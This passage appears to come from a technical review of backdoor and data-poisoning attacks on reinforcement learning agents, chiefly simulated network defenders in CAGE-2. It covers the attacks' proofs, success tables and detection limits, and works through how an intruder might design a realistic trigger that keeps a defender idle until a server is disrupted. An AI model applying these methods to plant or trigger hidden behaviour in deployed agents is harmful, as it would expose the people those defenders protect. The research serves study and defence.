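Stealth is harder to prove here, because crediting the target action with a better outcome makes some policies look better than they are. The proof uses two facts about ordinary states. First, replacing an action with the best one never lowers a policy's value, so every policy is worth at least as much in M′ as in M. Second, a policy that is optimal in M′ has the same value in both tasks, because it would have chosen the best action anyway. If another policy earned more than this one in M, it would also earn more in M′, which contradicts the assumption that this one is optimal there.

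The paper also states the converse, that a policy optimal in M is optimal in M′ in ordinary states. The printed proof applies the first fact in the wrong direction. Comparing the policy with one that is optimal in M′ fixes the proof, though the poisoner needs only the original statement.

A poisoner who can edit only training records cannot change which action the environment carries out, so Q-Incept changes the records of what happened. It trains its own Q-network on the agent's unaltered experience, uses it to find steps where the agent's action was much better or much worse than expected, and adds the trigger to some of them. If the action was good, it changes the record to show the target action. It leaves bad actions as they were, so the agent associates ignoring the trigger with poor results. In the network example, a record in which the defender isolated a machine and the network survived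 is changed to show that the defender saw the trigger, did nothing, and the network survived. The method later planted a backdoor in a CAGE-2 defender.

### Daze: punishment without rewards

SleeperNets and Q-Incept both read and change rewards. Daze, which Rathbun and colleagues designed in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* for a dishonest simulator developer, does neither. With probability β, the simulator shows the agent a triggered state. What it does next depends on the agent's choice:

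- If the agent takes the target action, the simulator shows it the same state without the trigger and lets it choose again. The task has not moved on.
- If the agent takes any other action, the simulator ignores it and carries out random actions for several steps. The observations during these steps carry a mark of their own, and the paper calls the agent "dazed".

In the one-decision task, a defender that does nothing on seeing the trigger gets its turn back, isolates the machine and earns 9. If it tries to isolate the machine immediately, its action is replaced by a random choice between the two actions, which is worth 4.5 on average. Obedience is therefore the better policy, and every reward is genuine. In the working version, handing back the turn uses up a step, so obedience is worth 0.9 · 9 = 8.1, still well above 4.5. A defender with 68 actions, like the one in the 32-machine network,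 would seldom get the right action by chance, so the punishment for disobeying would usually be worse.

The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy for the honest task. Given this, Rathbun and colleagues prove that any optimal policy in M′ always takes the target action in triggered states and is also optimal in M in ordinary states. They compare M′ with a harmless version in which a dazed agent keeps control of its actions. The best achievable return from an ordinary or triggered state is the same in both, because an agent that always obeys is never dazed. If an optimal policy in M′ sometimes disobeyed, it would earn exactly as much as a policy in the harmless version that sometimes chose to act at random. That policy would then be optimal too, which the assumption rules out. Stealth follows because a policy that always obeys is never made to act at random,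 and without the random actions M′ works like M.

The assumption can fail in some states, for example where two routes are equally long and choosing between them at random does no harm. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the result should still hold as long as the agent has some chance of later reaching a state where random actions do harm. A network defender faces many such states during an active intrusion. In a quiet network, where many actions change little, the punishment would probably be weaker and the agent slower to learn.

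A range check cannot find Daze, because Daze does not change the rewards. A stricter check, which recalculates each reward from the recorded state and action, should expose many of Q-Incept's changes if it runs on a machine that the poisoner does not control, but it would also miss Daze. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code people can inspect, but concede that inspection can fail. Developers of robotics simulators routinely add random disturbances to make agents more robust, and a malicious developer could present the dazed steps as such disturbances.

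### Published limits on poisoning

Other proofs show that some poisoning attacks must fail. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study a poisoner who sits between the agent and its environment and tries, without a trigger, to make the agent follow a target policy in every state. The poisoner may interfere only when the agent departs from that policy. A successfully poisoned agent follows the policy nearly all the time, so tampering at those steps too would make the total amount of tampering grow in proportion to the length of training.

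They prove that if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, there are tasks where changing rewards alone cannot succeed. Their example has two states and lasts two steps. One action stays in the current state and the other switches states. Staying earns 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. The poisoner wants the agent always to stay, which earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from state 1. The poisoner can cut the reward for switching to 0, but it cannot reduce the 0.6 for staying in state 2, because the target policy prescribes that action. An agent that starts in state 1, switches and then stays therefore earns at least 0.6, which beats always staying by at least 0.1.

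The same example defeats a poisoner who can change only the agent's actions, although in that case the proof shows only that the target policy is not strictly better than every other policy. A poisoner who can change both actions and rewards always succeeds. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the poisoner carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. Every choice then has the same effect on the environment, and only the target action earns a reward. The total tampering grows roughly with the square root of the number of training episodes, and the poisoner needs no knowledge of the task. If rewards are unbounded, changing rewards alone is enough, because the poisoner can penalize the other actions by any amount.

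*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation for testing whether a task is vulnerable. It applies to linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. These include any task with finitely many states and actions. The calculation searches for false rewards that make the target action better than every alternative, by the largest possible margin, in every state the target policy visits. The false rewards must leave the target policy's own rewards unchanged and stay within a size limit. If the best margin is positive, an attack can succeed with total tampering that grows more slowly than the length of training. If it is zero or negative, no such attack can succeed against every standard learning algorithm. In the two-state example, the margin is −0.1, which matches the 0.1 by which switching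 wins.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the calculation on linear approximations of three control tasks. For each task, they used 100 approximations that the calculation predicted to be vulnerable and 100 that it predicted to be robust. The agent learned the poisoner's policy in 97% to 100% of cases in the vulnerable group, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases in the robust group. The same task could fall into either group, depending on which approximation the software learned, so they give no guarantee about the original tasks.

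Neither result rules out the backdoors described above. A backdoor with a fixed β alters a constant share of training steps, so its total tampering grows in proportion to the length of training. SleeperNets and Q-Incept also change the rewards for the target action, while Daze doesn't change rewards at all. The limits do show that a poisoner who can reach only a defender's reward signal, and must keep total tampering small, may be unable to impose a chosen policy on it. Someone would have to approximate a network simulator in linear form to find out whether a particular defender has this protection. The attack that combines false rewards with substituted actions would also be easy to notice. If its target policy were to do nothing, the defender would actually do nothing throughout training, and the intruder would keep winning.

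### What the backdoor proofs assume

All three backdoor proofs depend on the rule that triggered states never coincide with ordinary ones. Without it, honest and tampered records of the same state would contradict each other. Suppose the trigger pattern sometimes occurs naturally, and the defender's records of doing nothing there mix tampered ones worth 10 with honest ones worth 0. Isolating is worth 9 whether or not the records are tampered, so doing nothing looks better only if more than nine in ten of the do-nothing records are tampered. Rathbun and colleagues expect backdoors to survive some overlap if the natural occurrences are rare enough. For CAGE-2, they avoided the problem by adding a yes-or-no value to the defender's observations and setting it to 1 when the trigger was present.

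A real defender's sensor feed may have no unused value to serve as the trigger. In the 32-machine network, a poisoner would have to overwrite some of the 80 readings, perhaps to show infections on two machines that the intruder could not have reached. Two ordinary states that differ only in those readings would look identical once the trigger was present. This breaks another assumption, that every triggered state corresponds to exactly one ordinary state. Rathbun and colleagues consider this harmless in practice, since the poisoner sees the ordinary state before adding the trigger. But the agent sees only the triggered state, so it would have to learn one response for both.

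The theorems also describe optimal policies, while deep RL only approximates them. In theory the size of β hardly matters, because an optimal policy must be optimal in every state it can reach, however rarely it gets there. In practice, an agent that seldom sees the trigger may never learn the target action, and the measured success of these attacks varies widely with β and the task. Stealth can suffer too, because a neural network does not store a separate value for each state, so what it learns about triggered states can affect its choices in similar ordinary states. The proofs also assume that the agent observes the complete state, but a network defender with imperfect sensors does not.

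Each attack also assumes a particular kind of access:

| Attack | What the poisoner reads | What the poisoner changes | Where the poisoner must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | finished training episodes | observations and rewards | on the training machine |
| Q-Incept | finished training episodes | observations, rewards and recorded actions | on the training machine |
| Daze | the agent's actions | observations and the actions carried out | in the simulator's code |

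SleeperNets and Q-Incept need access that Rathbun and colleagues call invasive, often amounting to malware that can read and write the training machine's memory. An attacker with that much control could plausibly damage a defender in simpler ways, but a backdoor keeps the damage hidden until the trigger appears. Daze requires less access, though it works only if the victim chooses to use the attacker's simulator. An intruder who can only falsify sensor readings on a live network, like the attacker in Han and colleagues' experiments, has too little access for any of these proofs to apply. The proofs also don't cover backdoors that someone writes into a finished policy's weights. For these, Vyas and colleagues argue separately that the smaller the planted weights are, the harder it is to detect a change in performance on clean inputs.

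## Backdoor tests on a simulated network defender

The proofs show that a perfect learner would acquire the backdoor. Only one published experiment seems to have tested whether a network defender acquires it in practice. Rathbun and colleagues trained a defender in CAGE-2 and attacked it with Q-Incept, which relabels some of the agent's good actions as the target action. In a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vyas (2025) calls the test the exception in a field that relies on simpler benchmarks, but criticises it as unrealistic.

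### The network and its rules

CAGE-2 simulates an attack on a factory's computer network. The network has 13 hosts in three subnets, according to *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026). The user subnet has five ordinary machines, the enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own isolated host, and the operational subnet has three hosts and the server that keeps the factory running. Firewalls separate the subnets, so an intruder has to pass through the enterprise subnet to reach that server.

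The intruder starts each episode in full control of one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from that machine. According to Kiely and colleagues, the intruder then discovers the hosts on a subnet, discovers the services on one of them, exploits a weakness, escalates to full control, and disrupts the host. Escalation always succeeds after a successful exploit.

The defender sees 52 bits, four for each of the 13 hosts. Some of each host's bits record how much access the intruder has gained there (*Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024)). Two of the defender's 145 actions, doing nothing and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other 143 come from eleven actions that can each be applied to any host: examining it, removing the intruder, restoring the machine, and setting up one of eight kinds of decoy.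 Removal carries no penalty but fails once the intruder has full control of the host, while restoration still works.

The penalties are the same as in the first CAGE challenge, and the reward at each step is

r = −0.1 · (h − 1) − v − x − 10m,

where h and v are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers under the intruder's full control, x is 1 if the defender restored a machine, and m is 1 if the intruder disrupted the operational server. The −1 after h excuses the machine that the defender cannot clean. No reward is ever positive, and a perfect episode scores 0.

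### What the attack achieved

Rathbun and colleagues trained the defender for 5 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small steps. The trigger was a 53rd yes-or-no value at the end of the observation, and the target action was to do nothing. They held all three attacks to the range of rewards that honest training had produced so far. They measured each attack over five training runs, with these average results:

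| Poisoning rate β | Q-Incept: success | Q-Incept: benign return | TrojDRL: success | TrojDRL: benign return | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: benign return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30.6% | −44.2 | 0% | −39.3 | 0% | −57.8 |
| 1% | 93.2% | −45.5 | 5.6% | −53.1 | 0.06% | −50.2 |
| 1.5% | 100% | −51.0 | 2.2% | −52.8 | 0.5% | −41.4 |
| 2% | 98.6% | −49.4 | 5.1% | −64.4 | 1.9% | −50.7 |

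An unpoisoned defender scored −45.2 on average. (For Q-Incept at 0.5%, the paper's appendix gives −48.6 instead of −44.2.)

The 93.2% average has a standard deviation of 15.1 points. If that is the spread across the five runs, it is almost the largest possible for this average, and four defenders must have been at about 100% and one at about 66%. A poisoner who trains one defender would then probably get a reliable backdoor, with some risk of an unreliable one. At β = 0.5%, the standard deviation is about the same, but the average is much lower.

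The returns are weaker evidence of stealth because they are noisy. At β = 1%, the poisoned and unpoisoned defenders differ by only 0.3 points, but the unpoisoned defender's score has a standard deviation of 15.7, and with five runs each the uncertainty on the difference is about 8 points. The test could therefore miss a loss of 10 points, the penalty for one disruption of the operational server. TrojDRL's defenders at β = 0.5% scored better than unpoisoned ones, probably by chance. An operator comparing a single suspect defender with a clean one would face the same noise, so on CAGE-2 the variation between training runs is enough to hide a good deal of damage.

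The unpoisoned defender was also not strong. Over 100 steps, the best entries in the CAGE-2 competition lost about 11 to 14 points against an intruder who knows the network and 16 to 20 against one who explores it. The comparison is rough because episode length and intruder affect these scores. It is still unknown whether a defender that loses more points from an idle step would be harder to corrupt.

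An ablation, which repeats the experiment with one component removed, showed that Q-Incept depends on relabelling on CAGE-2. Without it, success stayed below 5%, even with the same choice of steps and the same false rewards. A plausible reason is that a defender with 145 options seldom chooses to do nothing. Nearly every triggered record would then show some other action followed by the worst possible reward, and the agent would learn that the trigger predicts a penalty but not how to avoid it. Relabelling adds records in which the agent does nothing and avoids the penalty. By the end of training, Q-Incept was relabelling about 87% of the steps it poisoned on CAGE-2, against roughly half in the other tasks. Rathbun and colleagues infer that good and bad actions differ more in value on CAGE-2, and that the defender increasingly chose the good ones.

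SleeperNets may have failed for a different reason. The rewards it inserts cancel the agent's expected future return, which is never positive in CAGE-2. The inserted rewards are therefore usually well above 0, and the limit on rewards cuts them to 0 whether or not the agent takes the target action. The trigger then gives the agent almost no incentive to take that action. Nobody has tested this explanation.

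### The same attack on other tasks

Rathbun and colleagues ran the three attacks on six other tasks: four Atari video games, a simplified driving task called Highway Merge, and Safety Car, in which a simulated robot car must reach a goal safely. The table shows the higher of the two poisoning rates they used for each task.

| Task | Target action | β | Q-Incept | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Return with Q-Incept | Unpoisoned return |
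|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | move right | 0.3% | 100% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 18,381 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | move down | 0.3% | 100% | 4.4% | 0% | 392 | 380 |
| Pacman | do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 583 | 629 |
| Breakout | do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 461 | 477 |
| Safety Car | accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 12.00 | 12.03 |
| CAGE-2 | do nothing | 1% | 93.2% | 5.6% | 0.06% | −45.5 | −45.2 |
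| Highway Merge | merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 14.85 | 15.17 |

Q-Incept fell short of 100% success only on CAGE-2 and Highway Merge, although the poisoner altered a larger share of steps there. On Q\*bert, a poisoning rate of β = 0.03% was enough for 98.3% success. That is about 4,500 altered steps in a run of 15 million, whereas the attack on CAGE-2 altered 50,000 of 5 million steps for a slightly worse result. Halving the poisoning rate cut success by two thirds on CAGE-2, while success stayed at 100% on Breakout and Safety Car.

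For Highway Merge, Rathbun and colleagues offer three reasons. The rewards are only positive, so the poisoner cannot punish the agent for not taking the target action; the agent learns the task quickly, which leaves little time to poison it; and an episode ends as soon as the car crashes. The lack of time seems to matter most, because Q-Incept reached 93.4% when the poisoner started with a fully trained Q-network instead of training one alongside the victim.

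They are less sure about the explanation for CAGE-2, but suspect its large number of actions and the fact that doing nothing is never the best choice. The reward formula supports the second explanation, since examining a host or setting a decoy carries no penalty and is usually more useful than waiting. Breakout also fits, because a player can often stand still without penalty and all three attacks succeeded there. Frogger is a counterexample, because a badly timed move down can end the game and Q-Incept still reached 100% with 0.3% of steps. The number of actions is therefore the better candidate, though separating the two explanations would require a CAGE-2 test with fewer actions or a more useful target action.

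All seven results come from PPO agents. The only test on another algorithm used a DQN agent on Q\*bert, where Q-Incept reached 92.6% at β = 0.5%. The attack also slowed training. On one desktop machine, Q\*bert ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets, and a victim who knew the normal speed might notice the slowdown.

### What a realistic trigger would require

Vyas objects that the CAGE-2 test "lacked realism" and does not resemble a backdoor likely to occur in practice. The objection applies mainly to the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues added the extra value partly to compare the three attacks fairly. The result shows that the training method works on this task, but not that an intruder could switch the backdoor on.

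No experiment has tested that second step. CAGE-2 has no isolation action, so a defender there that "fails to quarantine in specific circumstances" would be one that leaves an infected host alone while the trigger is present.

The trigger would have to appear somewhere in the 52 bits. Each host's four bits allow 16 patterns. If the software that encodes the observation never produces one of them, that pattern would make a trigger that never appears by accident. But no event on the network could cause it, so only someone who controlled the encoding software could display it. An intruder without that control needs a pattern made of real alerts. Vyas suggests rare combinations of the control flags in network packets, or particular sequences of packet sizes. These triggers would suit a defender that reads raw traffic, but the 52 bits record neither flags nor packet sizes, so a CAGE-2 defender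 would not see them unless they also changed a host's status.

Intruders can influence what a defender sees. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) describes the CAGE-2 defender as observing every intruder action by default, so the intruder could set bits in the defender's observations by choosing which hosts to attack. This control is imperfect, because *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in the original simulator that hid some exploits from the defender. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for simulating intruders whose behaviour includes poisoning and evasion attacks on learned defenders. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) describes a test on a 10-machine network, where a defender could isolate machines or migrate them to another network. The defender did much worse when the intruder mixed in actions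 that looked like ordinary use. This was deception without a planted trigger, but it shows that harmless-looking activity can change a defender's choices.

The trigger also has to be rare in normal use, and *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that CAGE-2 includes a simulated user whose activity causes false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trigger is an alert on each of three particular hosts in the same step. Sensors catch each alert 90% of the time, and ordinary activity raises a false one on each host in 3% of steps. If these events are independent,

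- an intruder who sets off all three alerts produces the full trigger 0.9³ = 73% of the time;
- the trigger appears by accident in 0.03³ = 0.0027% of steps, or about once in 37,000.

Over 5 million training steps, the trigger appears by accident about 135 times and is planted 50,000 times, so the accidents are probably too few to weaken the backdoor. A deployed defender that acted once a minute would meet the trigger by accident about every 26 days and wait for one turn. Adding a fourth alert to the trigger makes accidents 33 times rarer but lowers the intruder's success rate to 66%.

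The combination is harder to produce in CAGE-2 because the intruder takes one action per turn, so three alerts could appear together only if earlier ones stayed visible. A real intruder can run several tools at once.

### How many idle steps it takes

The published success rate is how often the defender does nothing when it sees the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues did not measure what happened to the network as a result, and the damage depends on when the trigger appears and how long it lasts.

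One idle step usually loses the defender few points. If the intruder has just exploited a server and the defender waits, the intruder gains full control on its next move. The defender can then no longer use the removal action, which has no penalty, and has to restore the server, which loses one point. That is too little to notice against an average loss of 45 points.

A longer trigger is far more harmful. An intruder with full control of an enterprise server needs four successful moves to take the operational server and a fifth to disrupt it. The intruder moves first in each step of CAGE-2, so the disruption succeeds if the defender is idle for four steps in a row. An alert defender could have removed the intruder in any of those four steps. If the trigger lasts ten steps, the defender loses 10 points for the enterprise server, 7 for the operational server and 60 for six disruptions. The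 total of 77 is more than the unpoisoned defender lost on average in a whole episode. Decoys placed before the trigger appeared would delay the intruder, which usually needs at least two steps to recognise one.

A long trigger also requires a more reliable backdoor. A defender that always obeys the trigger will do so for four steps in a row, but one that obeys 66% of the time has only a 19% chance of obeying all four times, if its choices are independent. At the 30.6% measured for β = 0.5%, the chance is below 1%. The poisoner's most useful trigger would therefore be one that the intruder can keep switched on. In CAGE-2, an obvious place for it is the user machine that the defender can never clean, if the intruder can produce an unusual reading there.

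Bates and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders don't take turns in real incidents. When they let the order of moves vary in Yawning Titan, the intruder could sometimes act twice before the defender acted. A backdoor needs to spoil fewer of the defender's decisions when the intruder moves faster.

### Other simulators and agents that route traffic

There seems to be no published backdoor test in Yawning Titan or CAGE 4. The gap in CAGE 4 matters because it uses a team of defenders. *BLAST* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on teams of cooperating agents that exploits the influence one agent has over the others. Its motivating examples are games, driving and the sharing of computing work. If the attack also worked in network defense, a poisoner would need to corrupt only one member of a defending team, though the other members might make up for its failure.

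Graph-based defenders also appear to be untested. They process the network as a set of connected machines, which can help them handle layouts they have not seen. A trigger tied to particular positions in a fixed list of 52 bits might not work on them, but one defined by a pattern of connections might work on many networks.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a paper on defences, contains the closest experiment to a backdoor in network control. It builds ten backdoored policies in a mobile-network simulator by mixing 500 poisoned episodes with 2,000 clean ones. The trigger is a sequence of actions by a hostile device, and it counts as successful if the device disrupts another user's previously stable connection. This trigger needs no access to the agent's observations, which makes it more realistic than a bit added to them. However, the poisoning is much heavier, at 20% of episodes, and the policies manage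 connections instead of defending against an intrusion.

There seems to be no published test of a backdoor that makes an RL agent misroute traffic in a software-defined network (SDN). Han and colleagues and Borchjes and colleagues ran poisoning experiments on SDN defenders, but they planted no trigger, and their agents chose which machines to isolate rather than how to route packets. Q-Incept would not work unchanged on every routing agent, because it assumes a fixed list of actions and some routing agents set continuous values such as link weights. For Safety Car, Rathbun and colleagues first had to convert the continuous controls into a list of actions.

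A routing agent could still be an easier target than the CAGE-2 defender. Suppose that its reward depends only on delay, and that the target action sends traffic through a switch the intruder controls. If the detour adds a millisecond, the agent loses almost no reward by taking it, much as a Breakout player loses little by standing still. Training would therefore do little to discourage the detour, and a check of average delay would be unlikely to reveal it. A reward that also penalised traffic for leaving approved paths would make the target action harder to teach, though Frogger shows that a large loss of reward does not always prevent a backdoor.

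## Backdoor experiments in games, robots and other tasks

The CAGE-2 test covers one task and one trigger. Researchers have planted many more backdoors in agents that play video games, control robots, drive or trade, and have varied how much of the training the poisoner can tamper with. These experiments help identify the conditions a backdoor needs and which of those conditions a network defender would meet, but they cannot prove that one is vulnerable.

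### Altering experience during training

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) described in *TrojDRL* what they believed to be the first training-time backdoors in deep RL agents. They trained agents on six Atari games, with a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner of the screen as the trigger. The patch appeared in 20,000 of 80 million training states, so β was 0.025%.

The experiments covered two poisoners. One is a dishonest training service that can change states, actions and rewards. On half of the triggered steps, it makes the agent take the target action and sets the reward to +1. On the other half, it makes the agent do something else and sets the reward to −1. The other supplies the environment and cannot change the agent's actions, so it has to wait for the agent to choose the target action on its own. The agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when they saw the patch, and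 scored about as well as clean agents when they did not.

In Breakout, the team kept the patch on the screen until the agent lost a life. Agents poisoned by the dishonest service lasted 24 game states on average, and those poisoned by the dishonest environment lasted 26, roughly the time between two hits of the ball. A clean agent shown the same patch lasted 723 states, so the patch does not confuse agents in general. Without the patch, the poisoned agents survived about as long as a clean one.

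TrojDRL spaces its triggers evenly through training, and many of them land at moments when the target action does no harm. In 2024, Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, chose the moments instead. Their poisoner first practises on a simulator of the victim's task to estimate Q-values, and then scores each state by

Q(s, best action) − Q(s, a⁺),

the return that the agent would lose by taking the target action there. Only the highest-scoring states receive the trigger. The poisoner also tunes the trigger's pattern, so that learning it moves the policy's weights in much the same direction as learning the game does.

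This cut β to 0.003% in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The success rate was 100% in all four games, and scores without the trigger stayed between 94% and 100% of normal. At the same rates, TrojDRL reached 99.4% in Pong but only 16% to 35% in the other three. Choosing when to show the trigger also helped the attack after training. In Breakout, showing it in 0.47% of steps cut the agent's score by 85%.

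BadRL's low poisoning rate depends on the poisoner having a faithful simulator and, in the strong version of the attack, overriding the agent's actions. Cui and colleagues found a lower success rate when the poisoner could change only states and rewards. A poisoner targeting a CAGE-2 defender could meet the first requirement, because the simulator is public, but would seldom have an accurate model of a private company's network.

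SleeperNets adapts its false rewards to the agent's expected future return, and it does not need to override the agent's actions or use a simulator. Rathbun and colleagues tested it on six tasks, with three training runs each, against TrojDRL without action overrides and BadRL with a hand-made trigger. The table gives attack success rates and the benign return as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100%.

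| Task | SleeperNets: success | TrojDRL: success | BadRL: success | SleeperNets: return | TrojDRL: return | BadRL: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 26.6% | 98.1% |
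| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 84.4% |
| Q\*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Atari games were the easiest targets for TrojDRL, which is one reason to doubt that results from them apply elsewhere. In Car Racing, TrojDRL's average attack success rate was 73.0% with a standard deviation of 46.7 points, which is consistent with two runs at about 100% and one near 19%. Its agents also earned only about a quarter of their normal return, so the victim would probably have discarded them.

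The poisoner stopped altering training steps whenever the attack's success rate reached 100% and resumed when it fell. This reduced β, the share of steps altered, to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading. On Highway Merge, the success rate exceeded 95% with β = 0.25%.

These results assume that nobody clips the rewards. With clipping, as in the comparison with Q-Incept, SleeperNets almost never succeeded on Highway Merge.

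### Altering a stored dataset

An operator who cannot let an untrained agent experiment on a live network might train it on records of past incidents. In offline RL, the agent learns only from such a fixed set of states, actions and rewards. The standard algorithms assign low values to actions that the records do not support, which makes a crude backdoor hard to plant.

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed an attack to get past this caution. The poisoner trains its own model on the clean records and picks the 5% of records that this model predicts worst, since they influence learning most. In each of these records, the poisoner

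1. sets one sensor reading to its 95th percentile, a high but ordinary value, and leaves the related readings unchanged;
2. replaces the action with a nearby one that the model expects to do badly;
3. assigns a high reward.

Any single reading in a poisoned record looks normal. Only the combination is odd, because readings that usually rise together no longer do.

The team attacked three offline algorithms on three simulated walking and running robots, and reported rewards rather than success rates. Under the most cautious algorithm, the two-legged walker scored 3,430 without the trigger and 452 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps. When it appeared every 20 steps, the walker still scored 3,166, a loss of 8%. The score of Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell from 1,941 to 33 with a trigger every 10 steps. Its score without the trigger was close to the roughly 2,000 that an unpoisoned agent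 earns. Poisoning 10% of the records instead of 5% halved Hopper's score without the trigger to 937, a drop that would have revealed the attack.

The comparisons don't include an unpoisoned agent shown the same trigger, and a false reading might make any walking robot stumble. A version of the attack that poisoned 5% of the records at random provides a partial check. With the trigger every 10 steps, that walker's score dropped only from 3,485 to 2,972, so most of the damage to the walker came from training rather than from the false reading itself. Hopper's score dropped from 1,989 to 1,031 in the same check, so the false reading may explain more of the damage there.

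This trigger has a close counterpart in network data. The readings could show a machine under the intruder's full control with no earlier sign of a scan or an exploit. Each of these readings is ordinary, but they seldom occur together. A sensor that misses one alert in ten would also produce this combination by accident, a problem that does not arise in the robot tasks because their readings are exact.

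In behavioural cloning, an agent learns without rewards by copying an expert's recorded actions. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, poisoned recordings of the game Car Racing, in which the agent chooses among five actions. They added a small red patch to some of the images in which the expert accelerated and left everything else, including the recorded actions, unchanged.

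With the patch on 5% of those images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, the policy accelerated on 96.45% of patched images, compared with 30.8% for an unpoisoned policy. Without the patch, the poisoned policy scored 839 on average and the clean one 841. Showing the patch at 100 random moments lowered the score from 833 to 795, but the score fell to about −4,700 when the attacker chose 100 moments at which the policy was almost certain of some other action. To choose those moments, the attacker needed to see the policy's action probabilities, which an intruder on a network normally could not do.

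A defender could learn in the same way from logs of what human analysts did. Someone with access to the logs could add a signal to records in which the analysts rightly waited, and a reviewer who checked every decision would find nothing wrong. Quiet networks produce many such records. Because nothing was happening in those records, the signal might make the policy wait only when there are no alerts. But the Car Racing policy accelerated into bends, where the expert would have turned, so this limit may not hold.

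### Another agent's behaviour as the trigger

All of these attacks require someone to edit what the agent observes in order to trigger the backdoor. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement by making an opponent's behaviour the trigger. In two-player contests between simulated robots, such as races and sumo wrestling, the victim starts to lose after the opponent stands still for a moment.

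The attacker in this study is a dishonest developer who supplies the finished policy. The developer first trains an agent to lose as quickly as possible by reversing the reward and adding a penalty for every step. The developer then writes a program that plays to win until the opponent gives a signal, when it switches to the losing agent. A buyer could spot the switch in the code, so the developer records the program's games and trains a neural network to imitate them. The network has a memory of earlier steps, which lets it keep losing after the signal ends.

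The table gives results over 1,000 games for each contest.

| Contest | Wins, clean agent | Wins, backdoored, no signal | Wins after signal | Losses, backdoored, no signal | Losses after signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (two-legged) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
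| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The signal lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the two-legged race, however, the victim also lost less often after the signal, because 69% of the games ended in a tie. In Sumo, the backdoor lowered the win rate by about seven points even when nobody gave the signal.

This attack needs a much higher poisoning rate than those on Atari agents. In the four-legged race, the triggered agent still won 44.2% of games at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 26.0% at 40%. A longer signal also worked better. The agent won 40.9% of these races when the signal was standing still for five steps, and 5.0% when it lasted 100 steps.

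A network defender resembles the victim in these contests because it learns what the other side is doing mainly by watching it. If the intruder's own actions triggered a backdoor, the sensor readings would be accurate, so protecting them from tampering would not prevent the attack. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier example from road traffic, in which a malicious car triggered a backdoor in a learned traffic controller by speeding up or slowing down.

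Giving the defender memory would make a backdoor more dangerous. In CAGE-2, an intruder needs the defender to be idle for four steps to disrupt the operational server. If the defender reacts only to its current readings, the trigger must appear at each of those steps. A defender with memory could see the trigger once and stay idle afterwards.

On a network, the signal would have to be something that sensors report and ordinary intruders rarely do, such as scanning the same three machines in an unusual order. Standing still would not work, because a paused intruder looks the same as no intruder. The defender would also have to detect the signal from incomplete alerts, whereas the simulated wrestlers could follow their opponent's movements continuously.

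*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes how an opponent can both plant a backdoor and trigger it. The victim trains alongside a ready-made policy from an outside supplier. That policy can only observe the game and choose its own moves, like any other player. One part of it plays to win, and another uses its moves to reward the victim for performing a chosen sequence of actions after a signal. Some teams, including Borchjes and colleagues, already train network defenders against a learned intruder, and such teams could download the intruder from someone else. A tampered intruder might stop attacking whenever the defender waited after the signal, so that waiting appeared to work.

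### A dishonest simulator

When an agent ignores the trigger, Daze punishes it by carrying out random actions, and never reads or changes a reward. Rathbun and colleagues first tested Daze on agents that control simulated robots. These agents output continuous values, such as the force on each joint, so the team counted a success when every value was within 0.2 of the target. For the first three tasks in the table, β was 1% and the trigger was an extra value added to the observation. The last two tasks use images from a depth camera. Each figure is the average of five training runs.

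| Task | Daze: success | TrojDRL: success | SleeperNets: success | Daze: return | Unpoisoned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
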